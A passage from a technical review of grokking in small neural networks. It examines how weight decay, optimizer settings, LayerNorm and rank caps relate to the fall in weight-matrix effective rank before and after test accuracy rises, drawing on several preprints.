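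For a chain of $L$ matrices with wide enough hidden layers, the same kind of penalty becomes harsher on weak directions. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, state the general result: the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a product with singular values $\sigma_i$ is

$$L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

The sum is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm. With $L=1$ it is the ordinary squared norm, and with $L=2$ it is the nuclear norm. With one layer, a direction of strength 0.01 adds 0.01% as much to the sum as a direction of strength 1. This rises to 1% with two layers, 5% with three and 40% with ten. As $L$ grows, the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the exact rank.

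The extra pressure can also remove directions that the data supports. With three layers, the growth law becomes $3\sigma(\sigma^{1/3}g-\lambda)$, so a direction with $\sigma = 0.001$ shrinks unless its pull $g$ is more than ten times $\lambda$. Both results are for linear chains. The matrices around a ReLU do not multiply directly, so the formula is at most a guide for them.

### What small batches add

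*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) gives another argument for low rank, one that does not depend on a product of matrices. The paper studies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a small random batch of examples. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is the layer's input vector times a vector of error signals, so it is a matrix of rank one. A batch of $B$ examples therefore changes the layer by a matrix of rank at most $B$.

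Now look back $n$ steps. If decay removes a fraction $\delta$ of the weights per step, the current matrix is

$$W_T=(1-\delta)^n\,W_{T-n}+(\text{the last } n \text{ updates, each partly decayed}).$$

The updates together have rank at most $Bn$, and the older part shrinks as $n$ grows. If $n$ is large enough to push that part below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the matrix, scaled to norm one, lies within $\varepsilon$ of a matrix whose rank is at most

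$$\frac{m\,B\,\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\delta}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of vectors the matrix multiplies per example, which is 1 for a fully connected layer. The theorem also assumes that the norm of the matrix levels off late in training.

This bound gives no information about the usual grokking transformer, which trains on all 2,822 examples at once. With $\delta=0.001$ and a tolerance of 10%, it allows $W_{\rm in}$ a rank of 8.5 million, but the matrix's rank cannot exceed 128. Stronger decay would not make the bound useful, because $\delta$ must be below 1, which keeps the bound above 1,900 for any tolerance below 100%. Even with a single example per step, decay would have to shrink the weights by about 2.3% at each step to bring the bound down to 128. The proof also covers only plain SGD. AdamW divides each entry of the gradient by a different number, which can turn a rank-one matrix into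 a full-rank one.

The qualitative predictions were more accurate. Galanti and colleagues trained 18-layer image classifiers and found that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank of the weight matrices. They measured rank by counting the singular values above a thousandth of the largest one, so a low rank means that most singular values were nearly zero by comparison. The effect on generalization was marginal.

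### Low rank as the end of a long wait

None of this explains why a network would generalize long after it fits its training data. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that a large initialization and a small weight decay can cause this delay. Suppose the initial weights are a fixed vector times a large number $\alpha$. The network's outputs are then so sensitive to the weights that a slight change in the weights' direction is enough to fit the training data. The network behaves like a linear model on features fixed at initialization, and can do so for a long time.

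Meanwhile decay shrinks the length of the weight vector roughly like $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$. At about

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\alpha$$

the large scale is gone and a slight change of direction no longer suffices. The network then moves to a solution with a small norm, or a large margin if it is a classifier. This move takes much less time than the wait before it, so test accuracy can jump abruptly.

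Lyu and colleagues apply this to matrix completion with $W=UU^{\top}-VV^{\top}$ and squared error on the visible entries. In the early phase, the network fills every hidden entry with 0. In the late phase, it looks for the matching matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, because the squared entries of $U$ and $V$ add up to at least $\|W\|_*$. For example, take a corner of a multiplication table with one entry hidden:

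$$W=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&x\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows and columns stand for the factors 2 and 1, so the right answer is $x=1$. At $x=0$ the nuclear norm is 5.66 and the effective rank is 1.5. As $x$ rises, the nuclear norm falls to 5 at $x=1$, where the matrix has rank one, and then rises again. The training loss is zero at both values of $x$, so the late improvement comes entirely from the decay, which lowers the rank and the test error together.

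The small-norm solution recovers the hidden matrix only if that matrix has the smallest nuclear norm of all those that fit the known entries, and even a rank-one matrix can fail this condition. On a conference poster, Lyu and colleagues illustrate the late phase with a 3 × 3 multiplication table in which four entries, including the 9, are hidden. The full table has a nuclear norm of 14. Replacing the 9 with an 8 lowers the norm to 13.7, so minimizing it would not recover the table. Lyu and colleagues also constructed tasks that show what they call "misgrokking", where the network starts with perfect test accuracy and suddenly loses much of it when it moves to the small-norm solution.

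The predicted $1/\lambda$ dependence appears in several experiments. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 with plain gradient descent and so little weight decay that shrinking the weights by a factor of $e$ took 5 million steps. The network had fitted its training data by step 1 million, and its test accuracy jumped to 100% between steps 1 million and 10 million. Xu varied the weight decay of the two-task transformers and recorded the first step at which test accuracy on addition reached 90%.

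| Weight decay | Grokking onset (90%) | Onset × decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | never | |

Between weight decays of 0.1 and 0.5, the time to onset is roughly inversely proportional to the decay. Doubling the decay from 0.5 to 1.0 shortened it much less, so something other than decay must have limited the speed there. Decay also doesn't determine the time precisely, since Mehendale and Chopra's transformers grokked at widely different steps with the same setting.

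*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives this kind of scaling for linear models trained with momentum. Some combinations of weight changes leave every training prediction the same. The gradient of the training loss is zero along them, so only decay can remove the components left there by initialization, which can spoil the test predictions. Kim finds that the waiting time differs between AdamW-style decay and a penalty added to the loss. In this account, decay helps by removing components that don't affect the training predictions, and these need not be the weakest singular directions of any particular matrix.

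### When decay keeps the rank up

In Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, weight decay limits the late fall in effective rank instead of causing it. The table covers the first-layer matrix $W_1$ from step 20,000 to step 100,000, except for the onset, which comes earlier, and the last column, which measures the fall from the peak after the onset. The size of a group of directions is the square root of the sum of their squared singular values.

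| Weight decay | Grokking onset (95%) | Largest singular value | Size of the weakest 63 directions | Late fall in effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,700 | 114 → 251 | 320 → 358 | 14.9% |
| 0.001 | 12,700 | 113 → 249 | 320 → 354 | 14.4% |
| 0.01 | 12,700 | 111 → 205 | 320 → 347 | 9.7% |
| 0.05 | 12,800 | 101 → 151 | 321 → 342 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 13,400 | 92 → 108 | 311 → 346 | 0.5% |

The weak directions ended up at about the same size in every row. At a weight decay of 0.1, decay alone would have shrunk them to 0.03% of their size over these 80,000 steps. They grew slightly instead, so the gradient updates must have continually offset the decay. This fits the squared-error loss, which requires nearly every frequency. Decay had little to remove at the bottom of the spectrum and mainly limited growth at the top.

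The leading directions grow because the network's outputs are still too small. At step 20,000 the median output for the correct answer was about 0.60, against a target of 1. Doubling every weight in this MLP multiplies the outputs by eight, so larger weights bring them closer to the target. The gradient step increasingly pointed along the weights, and the cosine between them rose from 0.19 to 0.89. At step 20,000 the outward push of the AdamW update was 2.4 times the pull of weight decay. By step 100,000 the ratio was only 1.1, and the growth had nearly stopped.

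How far the rank falls before then depends on $\epsilon$, which dominates AdamW's denominator at this stage. At step 20,000, the median of the other term, $\sqrt{\hat v}$, is $2\times10^{-9}$, a fifth of the usual $\epsilon$. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives larger steps and faster growth at the top of the spectrum. Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from an effective rank of 115, changing only $\epsilon$.

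| $\epsilon$ | Largest singular value at step 100,000 | Effective rank at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 85 | 117.8 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 120 | 114.8 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 203 | 104.8 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 318 | 94.7 |

Changing a constant meant to prevent division by zero shifted the final effective rank by 23, while test accuracy stayed at 100%.

Weight decay does speed up grokking in the MLP trained with cross-entropy. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.03 and then 0.1 moved the onset from step 10,100 to 4,500 and then 2,300, but the final effective rank of $W_1$ rose from 71 to 99 and then 116. So decay did not help this network generalize by lowering the rank of its first layer. At 0.3 and above, the weights shrank to almost zero, $W_1$ collapsed to rank one, and the network did not learn the task.

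### Grokking without decay

Other networks also grok without decay, but not reliably. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, a 2026 preprint on networks with about 12,000 weights, 20% of networks grokked on addition modulo 10 without decay, 27% with decay of 0.01, and 90% with 0.1. None grokked at 1.0, which the preprint attributes to excessive regularization. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), none of five networks trained with Adam on addition modulo 31 generalized without decay in 15,000 epochs, but all the runs with decay up to 0.003 did. The runs without decay soon had more weight in the combinations that leave the training predictions unchanged, as Kim's account would predict. But no single early threshold on that quantity predicted which networks would grok across all the training methods.

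Some of these failed runs might have generalized with more training. Lyu and colleagues report that their network eventually generalized perfectly without decay, but gradually. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), an MLP without decay generalized while its weight norm kept growing, so generalization does not require a shrinking norm. With further training, that network stopped generalizing. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) places generalization at about 1 million steps and its loss at about 10 million, and reports a much smaller drop in accuracy with a weight decay of 0.01. Decay can thus help preserve a solution that the network can find without it.

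*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes continuing to train a network with different amounts of weight decay after it had grokked a balanced-brackets task. Removing decay entirely lowered accuracy by only 0.009. The preprint concludes that decay drives the compression after grokking but does not drive generalization. The first claim is reasonable, but the second goes too far, since a network might need decay to reach a solution but not to keep it.

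Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, got fast and reliable grokking without weight decay by changing the architecture. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and rescaled the hidden vector to length one after the embedding and after each later block. They also normalized the output weights, which produce the scores, and multiplied the scores by 10. All ten runs passed 95% test accuracy, after 1,240 epochs on average. Only two of ten ordinary transformers with a weight decay of 1.0 passed 95% within 50,000 epochs. With rescaling alone, and no weight decay or normalized output weights, no run succeeded. Normalizing the output weights also changes the size of the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the geometry or the scale mattered.

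Hampton and colleagues then compared the embeddings of the two kinds of network after 50,000 epochs, using a version of the rescaled network whose embedding starts from sine and cosine waves. The embedding stayed spread out in the rescaled networks, which grokked quickly, and ended with an effective dimensionality of 80. In the ordinary networks with decay, which mostly failed to grok in the time available, it shrank to 23. The researchers did not report the ranks of the other matrices, so the rescaled networks could still have compressed elsewhere.

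## Whether the rank of weights falls before or after test accuracy rises

Effective rank falls over thousands of steps, and grokking can begin anywhere between the start and end of that fall. *Grokking, Rank Minimization and Generalization in Deep Learning* and the thesis by Yunis, for example, claim that low rank and generalization coincide, but do not specify whether they mean the start, the steepest point or the end of the fall. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) describes a clearer order, in which an entropy measure in a transformer rises until the network generalizes and then drops sharply.

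Two 2026 preprints measured the lag in steps, but they timed different points of the fall in rank and studied different networks and matrices. Mehendale and Chopra found that the effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$ in their transformers fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset. Truong found that the embedding of an MLP finished compressing 17,000–18,000 steps after the onset.

### A fall that spans the onset

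All 29 of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers that grokked had memorized by step 250, and their onsets came between steps 6,500 and 21,000, at step 11,900 on average. They computed the effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$ every 250 steps but ignored everything before step 4,000, because the decay of the random initial weights makes the rank fall early to about 60% of its starting value. A search for the steepest fall over the whole run could pick this early fall and wrongly place compression thousands of steps before the onset. The cut-off hides no transitions, since no run grokked before step 6,500.

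After a plateau, the effective rank falls again. To date this second fall, they took a centred five-checkpoint moving average of the effective rank and computed its slope. They dated the start of the fall to the first checkpoint of the unbroken stretch in which the slope is at least 20% of its peak.

| Point of the second fall in $W_{\rm in}$ | Average distance from the onset | Standard deviation |
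|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,888 steps before | 992 |
| Steepest point | 905 steps after | 506 |

Test accuracy averaged 34% when the rank began to fall, but varied widely between runs. In 28 of the 29 runs, the rank did not start to fall until accuracy had reached 10%, and in 25 it started before accuracy reached 50%. The rank fell fastest after the onset in 27 runs. Mehendale and Chopra summarize this by saying that compression follows the onset, which is true of the steepest point, but 37% of the fall had already happened by then.

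With a 90% threshold instead of 95%, the steepest point would lag the onset by up to 1,400 steps, and a 99% threshold would shorten the lag.

The smoothing has a smaller effect. Mehendale and Chopra tested their measure on artificial curves and found that it located a gradual fall exactly but placed a sudden drop 500 steps too early. This kind of error would make the measured lag too short. Smoothing can also make the fall appear to start a few hundred steps early, because each average includes two later checkpoints, but that is too little to move the average start past the onset.

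They had developed the measure on their first 15 random starts, where the steepest point lagged by an average of 964 steps. A measure chosen after looking at the data can fit those data by luck, so they trained 15 more transformers and applied the same measure. The average lag was 850 steps (95% confidence interval 560 to 1,140). The lag was positive in 14 runs and zero in the other. It is therefore unlikely to have come from the choice of measure, but the new runs used the same task, architecture and settings, so other transformers could have a different lag.

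The steepest point of the fall in rank also moves with the onset of grokking. When one transformer grokked 1,000 steps later than another, its rank fell about 1,020 steps later, and the correlation between the two times was 0.99. The timing of the steepest point had a standard deviation of 506 steps when measured from the onset, compared with 4,234 when measured from the memorization step. This rules out a fixed delay after memorization, but a slow process that begins at memorization and runs at a different speed in each network could still produce both the generalization and the low rank.

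A comparison of different networks at the same step shows that elapsed training time cannot explain the fall in rank either. The table gives the average number of singular directions that carry 99% of each matrix's squared size.

| Step | $W_{\rm in}$, not yet grokked | $W_{\rm in}$, already grokked | $W_E$, not yet grokked | $W_E$, already grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 (17 runs) | 43 (12 runs) | 48 | 39 |
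| 12,500 | 72 (9 runs) | 32 (20 runs) | 44 | 36 |
| 15,000 | 67 (8 runs) | 22 (21 runs) | 44 | 32 |

At step 15,000, networks that had grokked used a third as many directions of $W_{\rm in}$ as networks with the same settings that had not yet grokked. The number of embedding directions used differed much less between the two groups.

Weight decay could explain why the spectrum lags behind the network's behaviour, though nobody has tested this. The output count of $W_{\rm in}$ had completed half its fall nearly 1,800 steps before the effective rank fell fastest. Once the gradients stop rebuilding a direction, decay of 0.1% per step takes about 700 steps to halve its singular value and 2,300 steps to reduce it to a tenth. So the outputs could stop depending on a direction well before it disappears from the spectrum.

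### The MLP compresses after it has generalized

In Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, the effective rank of $W_1$ peaks at about 116 around the onset. They define the start of compression as the first step where the effective rank is more than 1% below its highest value so far.

| Task | Average onset (95%) | Start of compression | Steepest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 12,633 | 6,367 steps after | 9,667 steps after |
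| Multiplication modulo 97 | 12,633 | 6,300 steps after | 9,800 steps after |
| Addition modulo 113 | 15,567 | 6,700 steps after | 11,867 steps after |

Both points came after the onset in all 45 runs. Mehendale and Chopra chose their definitions using addition modulo 97, then applied them to the other two tasks. For addition modulo 97, 99% of the total fall came after the onset, so the order is much clearer than in the transformer.

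The exact figure of 6,367 steps means less, and it applies to only one training setup. A 1% fall is little more than one unit of effective rank, and the curve is nearly flat near its peak, so small fluctuations can move the measured start of the fall by thousands of steps. The standard deviation for addition modulo 97 was 3,248 steps. The size of the late fall also depends on the weight decay and on AdamW's $\epsilon$. At a weight decay of 0.1, the average fall is too small to count as compression under this definition.

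The MLP's strongest directions also keep changing. Mehendale and Chopra compared the 89 strongest output directions of $W_1$ at each stage with those at step 100,000, using the average cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. The cosine is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 0.77 for random ones of this size. It was only 0.84 around the onset, then rose to 0.93 by step 20,000 and 0.98 by step 50,000. The final subspace therefore formed mostly after the network had learned to generalize.

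Mehendale and Chopra also ran Granger tests on the MLP to check whether past changes in test accuracy improve predictions of changes in effective rank, beyond what past changes in effective rank already predict, and vice versa. Changes in accuracy helped predict changes in rank in all 15 runs, while the reverse was true in only six, or four after a correction for drift in the data.

The Granger tests add little to the measured lag. Mehendale and Chopra point out that accuracy is flat at 100% for most of training, so the tests largely reflect which change came first. The tests also use at most the previous four measurements, or 2,000 steps, which is much shorter than the 6,367-step lag. Their results must therefore come mainly from small changes in rank close to the transition. Even a convincing Granger result would show only that one series helps predict the other, which can happen when a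 third process drives both.

### How long the embedding keeps compressing

Truong asked how long the rank keeps falling after the onset. He trained MLPs with a learned embedding on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps. He held the norm of all the weights together at a multiple of the norm that an unconstrained network has when it groks. He used nine multiples from 1.00 to 1.40 for addition and seven from 1.05 to 1.35 for multiplication, with six random starts for each. Larger norms generally delayed grokking, so the experiment covers a range of onset times.

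Truong puts the onset at the first step where median test accuracy across the random starts reaches 90%. The floor is the level of the embedding's effective rank over the last tenth of training, computed with the squared variant. Compression ends at the first step after the onset where

$$r(t)\;\le\; r_{\rm floor}+0.1\,(r_{\rm onset}-r_{\rm floor}).$$

If the effective rank is 50 at the onset and the floor is 7, compression ends when the rank reaches 11.3. The median lag was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok.

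The tolerance of 10% strongly affects the result:

| Remaining share of the fall | Lag, addition | Lag, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| 10% | 18,000 | 17,000 |
| 5% | 24,750 | 25,500 |

Each halving of the tolerance adds 6,500–8,500 steps, as expected for a curve that flattens near its floor. Truong therefore claims only that the lag is at least 10,000 steps. If the same pattern held earlier in the fall, half of the fall would be over within roughly 2,000–3,000 steps of the onset. This is a rough extrapolation from three medians, but it shows how most of the fall can happen long before the end of an 18,000-step lag.

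Raising the accuracy threshold to 99% lengthened the lag to about 20,000 steps, although a later onset might be expected to shorten it. The formula is probably the reason, since a later onset leaves less of the fall to complete, which makes 10% of that remainder a stricter target.

The compression time followed the onset less closely than in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. The norm largely determined when the MLPs grokked, with rank correlations of 0.85 for addition and 0.90 for multiplication, but its correlations with the end of compression were only 0.29 and 0.18. Truong explains that networks with larger norms grok later but have a lower rank by then, so less compression remains. An earlier version of the experiment, with four or five norms per task, had given correlations of 0.95 and 0.40, which suggested that a single mechanism set the timing of both events, but the pattern weakened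 when he added more norms.

### The value at the onset against the floor

The embedding's rank keeps falling after the onset, so its rank at the onset doesn't predict its final rank well. In Truong's MLPs, the rank at the onset was typically 3–5 times the lowest rank reached. On addition, the rank fell from about 50 to 7 in the networks that grokked fastest and from about 10 to 4 in the slowest.

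Embeddings with nearly the same effective rank at the onset can also end up with very different ranks. Addition networks with a norm multiple of 1.00 went from an effective rank of 46 at the onset to 42 at the end, while those with a multiple of 1.05 went from 48 to 12. The networks that stayed at high rank levelled off near 99% test accuracy and never reached 100%, so Truong left them out of the lag calculations.

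Fixing the norm did not cause the gap, which also appeared with ordinary weight decay. In those runs, the median effective rank fell from 37 at the onset to 18 on addition, from 35 to 18 on multiplication, and from 23 to 3 on parity, where the network decides whether its input has an odd or even number of ones.

The gap was smaller in a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. With fixed norms, the median ratio of the onset value to the floor was 1.34 for the embedding and 1.48 for the unembedding. The ratios were similar with ordinary weight decay. The ratio was largest for $W_{\rm out}$, at up to 3.6. The embedding still took a median of 27,000 steps after the onset to approach its floor, or 0.63 times the onset time. These estimates are less reliable than those for the MLP because only 16 of the 21 runs with fixed norms reached 90% test accuracy, and some settings had only one successful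 run.

The floor depends on the setup. In the MLPs with fixed norms, a larger norm always gave a lower floor. Truong did not find this relation in the transformer, and under ordinary weight decay, the floor of the MLP's embedding rose as the decay got stronger. He reports the relation as a negative result because it did not generalize.

### LayerNorm changes how much compression is left

LayerNorm is a standard component of large transformers. It shifts and rescales each token's hidden vector to have mean zero and a fixed variance, then applies a learned scale and offset. The small transformers in most grokking experiments leave it out. Truong compared an MLP, a transformer without LayerNorm and the same transformer with it, all trained with ordinary weight decay for up to 60,000 steps. For each, he calculated the share of the embedding's total compression that was complete at the onset:

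$$\frac{r_{\rm start}-r_{\rm onset}}{r_{\rm start}-r_{\rm floor}}.$$

| Network | Share complete at the onset | Onset value divided by floor |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.66 | about 1.5 |
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | about 1.5 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | about 3.2 |

The two columns are closely related. Suppose an embedding's effective rank falls from 48 to 12. If 87% of the fall is complete at the onset, the rank is then about 17, or 1.4 times the floor. If only 25% is complete, the rank is 39, or 3.25 times the floor.

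Truong concludes that LayerNorm delays compression until after grokking. The drop in the share is not enough to establish this, because the share would also drop if LayerNorm made the onset earlier while compression continued at the same pace. Changes in normalization can shift the onset substantially, as they did in the fast-grokking transformers of Hampton and colleagues. The experiment does show that LayerNorm changes how compressed the embedding is at the onset, though Truong cautions that it used few random starts and that the exact sizes are uncertain.

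One possible explanation is scale invariance. If a layer rescales its input to a fixed size, multiplying the embedding by ten leaves the rest of the network unaffected. A network might then reach the right answers while its embedding still has high rank and compress it only later, as the weight norm changes. Truong tested this by adding only a rescaling of each embedding vector to a fixed size, without LayerNorm's mean subtraction, learned scale or later normalization steps. Before running the experiment, he wrote down two results that the explanation required:

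| Prediction | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most compression comes after the onset | share complete at the onset below 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Rank falls as the weight norm grows after the onset | correlation below −0.30 | −0.56 |

The second prediction held, but the first failed badly. The share was almost the same as in the transformer without any normalization, where it was 0.88 in this comparison. Truong therefore rejected the explanation. His control shows that rescaling the embedding vectors is not a sufficient cause. Full LayerNorm also rescales the inputs to later layers, so scale invariance elsewhere in the network could still matter. The mean subtraction or the learned scale could matter too.

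### When the floor is not the final level

The share and the lag both depend on where the effective rank settles, and in some runs it settled twice. With a weight decay of 0.5, Truong found MLPs whose embeddings had an effective rank of about 22 when they grokked. The rank stayed on a plateau for a long time, then fell to about 4 as the norm of all the weights roughly doubled. If he had stopped training on the plateau, he would have taken it for the final rank and concluded that most of the compression was complete at the onset, when the rank was actually still more than five times its final value.

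The second collapse could come from growth of the leading directions, as the late fall did in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, but checking this would require the individual singular values.

Mehendale and Chopra trained their transformers for only 25,000 steps. The last one to grok did so at step 21,000, which left 4,000 steps to observe any further fall in rank. If rank had kept falling with longer training, more than 63% of the fall in $W_{\rm in}$ would have come after the onset. The step at which rank fell fastest would have changed only if rank had later fallen even faster.

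### The two preprints date different events

| | Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Mehendale and Chopra, MLP | Truong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset threshold | 95% in each run | 95% in each run | 90%, median over runs (MLP) |
| Main matrix | $W_{\rm in}$ | $W_1$ | embedding |
| Rank measure | effective rank | effective rank | mainly the squared variant |
| Search begins | step 4,000 | step 1,000 | grokking onset |
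| Events dated | start and steepest point | 1% below the peak, and steepest point | within 10% of the floor |
| Length of training | 25,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps (MLP) |
| Could the event precede the onset? | yes | yes | no |

Two measures of when the rank falls can disagree widely even on the same curve, because they mark different points of the fall. Suppose a matrix's rank starts to fall exactly when test accuracy starts to rise, and its distance from its final value halves every 3,000 steps. The fall is steepest at the start, so timing it by its steepest point gives a lag of zero. Timing it by the point where 10% of the fall remains gives a lag of about 10,000 steps.

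Truong looks for the end of compression only among steps after the onset, so his lag cannot be negative. If an embedding had reached its floor before the network generalized, his formula would give a lag of about zero. The long positive lags therefore show that compression continues after the onset, but not that it begins there. The rank at the onset is better evidence, since a rank 3–5 times the floor means much of the compression is still to come.

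Truong measures compression from the start of training, so the share of 0.87 in the transformer without LayerNorm includes the decay of the random initial weights, which Mehendale and Chopra exclude. This may explain why the share seems to point the other way, with nearly all the compression over before the network generalizes. Neither preprint compares the two measures, but the difference follows from their definitions. Truong's transformers used weight decays of 1 to 3, at least as strong as Mehendale and Chopra's, so at a similar learning rate Truong's initial weights would also have nearly vanished within 4,000 steps.

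This choice can change whether most of the compression appears to come before or after the onset. If a matrix follows the average pattern of $W_{\rm in}$ in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers and starts with an effective rank of 100, the early decay lowers the rank to 60 and the second fall lowers it to 24. At the onset, the rank is about 47. The fall is then 37% complete if measured from the plateau, but 70% complete if measured from the start of training, because the second figure includes the early decay.

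Mehendale and Chopra also report shares that include the early decay. Counted this way, 78% of the fall in the embedding's rank came before the onset, close to the 87% that Truong found in his transformer without LayerNorm. The two preprints therefore largely agree about the embedding when both include the early decay, although they use different moduli, accuracy thresholds and versions of effective rank. A direct comparison would require applying both timing measures to the same runs, with the early decay removed.

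### Which changes come before, during and after

In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$ falls as test accuracy rises and continues to fall afterward. The two changes can fairly be said to "coincide" at the scale of a whole training run, but the rank is still falling when the network generalizes. In their MLP, the effective rank of $W_1$ falls after the transition, when test accuracy is already 100%.

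For the embedding, the evidence supports only the claim that compression ends after test accuracy rises. Truong's networks were still well above their floors at the onset, but his measure does not show when the fall began. When Mehendale and Chopra's transformers are compared at fixed steps, the networks that had grokked have somewhat fewer directions than those that had not, which fits a gradual change. Compression may therefore start before test accuracy rises, but neither preprint shows an early start separate from the decay of the random weights.

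Periodic structure in the weights, a different property from rank, does increase before test accuracy rises. Mehendale and Chopra measured how close each column of the embedding came to a single wave, using a score that is 0.5 for a perfect wave and 0.02–0.03 for unstructured weights. They recorded when the average score rose clearly above its level in the first 5,000 steps. This happened before the onset in all 14 transformers they tested, by a median of 5,250 steps. The rise does not reliably predict grokking, though, because it also occurred in all seven transformers that never generalized.

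Truong cites two other measurements that show how much the order depends on the quantity measured. Sivasankar found that a measure of synchronization between the network's Fourier components reached its later level about 1,700 steps before grokking. Tang and colleagues found that the embedding's topology changed, with a loop appearing among its points, roughly 1,000 steps after test accuracy rose. Each study used its own networks and definitions, so these lags cannot be placed on the same timeline as the lags in rank. The lags in weight rank also do not apply to activations. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as an Empirical Signature of Delayed Generalisation in Grokking* (Khanh, Hoa and colleagues, 2026) associates grokking with a fall in the spectral entropy of activations below a task-dependent threshold.

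## What happens when weights are forced to have low rank

If a falling rank helps a network generalize, forcing the network toward low rank early in training should make it grok sooner. If the fall is only a by-product, forcing it should make no difference, or should do harm by removing directions the network needs while it is still learning. Experimenters can cap the rank of a chosen matrix throughout training, or they can add a penalty to the loss, usually on the nuclear norm, which discourages weak directions but lets the network keep any that lower the loss enough. Both methods test whether low rank speeds up generalization. To test whether a network needs to lose rank, experimenters have to prevent a matrix from losing it.

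### A rank cap changes more than the rank

To cap a matrix at rank $r$, an experimenter writes it as a product $W=AB$, in which $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, and trains the two factors. This changes how the network learns even when $r$ is so large that it excludes no matrix. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$. Gradient descent changes $A$ by $-\eta GB^{\top}$ and $B$ by $-\eta A^{\top}G$, so for small steps the product changes by about

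$$\Delta W\approx-\eta\,(G\,B^{\top}B+AA^{\top}G)$$

instead of $-\eta G$. Directions in which the factors are already strong move faster. Weight decay also changes its effect, because decay on two factors penalizes the nuclear norm of their product.

Mehendale and Chopra compared each rank cap with a factorized control that uses the same product $AB$ with an inner dimension of 128. They scaled the initial factors so that the entries of $AB$ had the same variance as those of the original matrix.

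In the control, factorizing a matrix without limiting its rank was enough to change the onset of grokking (95% test accuracy) substantially. In the MLP, factorizing $W_1$ this way moved the onset from step 12,483 to step 1,667, a speed-up of about 7.5 times. The speed-up was 7.2 times on multiplication modulo 97 and 8.4 times on addition modulo 113. In the transformer, factorizing $W_{\rm in}$ delayed the average onset from step 10,500 to 14,100, and factorizing the embedding delayed it to 18,050.

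Mehendale and Chopra suggest that weight decay explains the difference. At the MLP's decay of 0.01, the nuclear-norm penalty is negligible and the network gets only the benefit of the altered gradient, which can speed up convergence in linear networks. At the transformer's decay of 1.0, the penalty is strong. If they are right, the transformer's slowdown is slight evidence against the idea that low-rank pressure helps, although the slowdown for $W_{\rm in}$ could be chance, given the spread between runs.

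An MLP capped at rank 32 grokked at step 4,133, about three times sooner than the ordinary MLP but about 2.5 times later than the control, a factorized MLP with no limit on its rank. Comparing it with the control isolates the effect of the cap and shows that the cap delayed grokking, whereas the comparison with the ordinary MLP alone would have suggested the opposite.

### Caps on the transformer

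In the transformer, Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank of either $W_{\rm in}$ or the embedding and did not constrain the other matrices. They trained five networks for each cap.

| Matrix | Inner dimension | Runs that grokked | Average onset of those runs | Average final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None factorized | | 5 of 5 | 10,500 | 100.0% |
| $W_{\rm in}$ | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 99.6% |
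| $W_{\rm in}$ | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 98.4% |
| $W_{\rm in}$ | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 95.5% |
| $W_{\rm in}$ | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 94.5% |
| $W_{\rm in}$ | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 50.6% |
| $W_E$ | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 100.0% |
| $W_E$ | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 31.8% |
| $W_E$ | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 83.1% |
| $W_E$ | 16 | 0 of 5 | | 11.9% |
| $W_E$ | 8 | 0 of 5 | | 13.7% |

Capping the rank of $W_{\rm in}$ at 32 barely changed the average onset of grokking relative to the control. Tighter caps made grokking later and less reliable. Uncapped networks typically use about 13 directions of this matrix in the finished solution, so caps of 16 and above leave room for it. The single success at rank 8 shows that 13 is not a strict minimum.

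The embedding was much more sensitive. Its final solution uses only about eight directions, yet just five of the 20 capped runs grokked, and none did with a cap of 16. At every cap, including those where every run failed, the capped matrix ended with an effective rank of 8–12, about the same as in the factorized control, so low rank in the embedding was clearly not enough for generalization.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude from these interventions that compression does not cause grokking. The results with capped rank are evidence against the simple causal claim that a lower initial rank makes grokking start earlier. How much more they show depends on how large the experiment was, how long it ran and when the caps were applied.

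### What five runs per cap can establish

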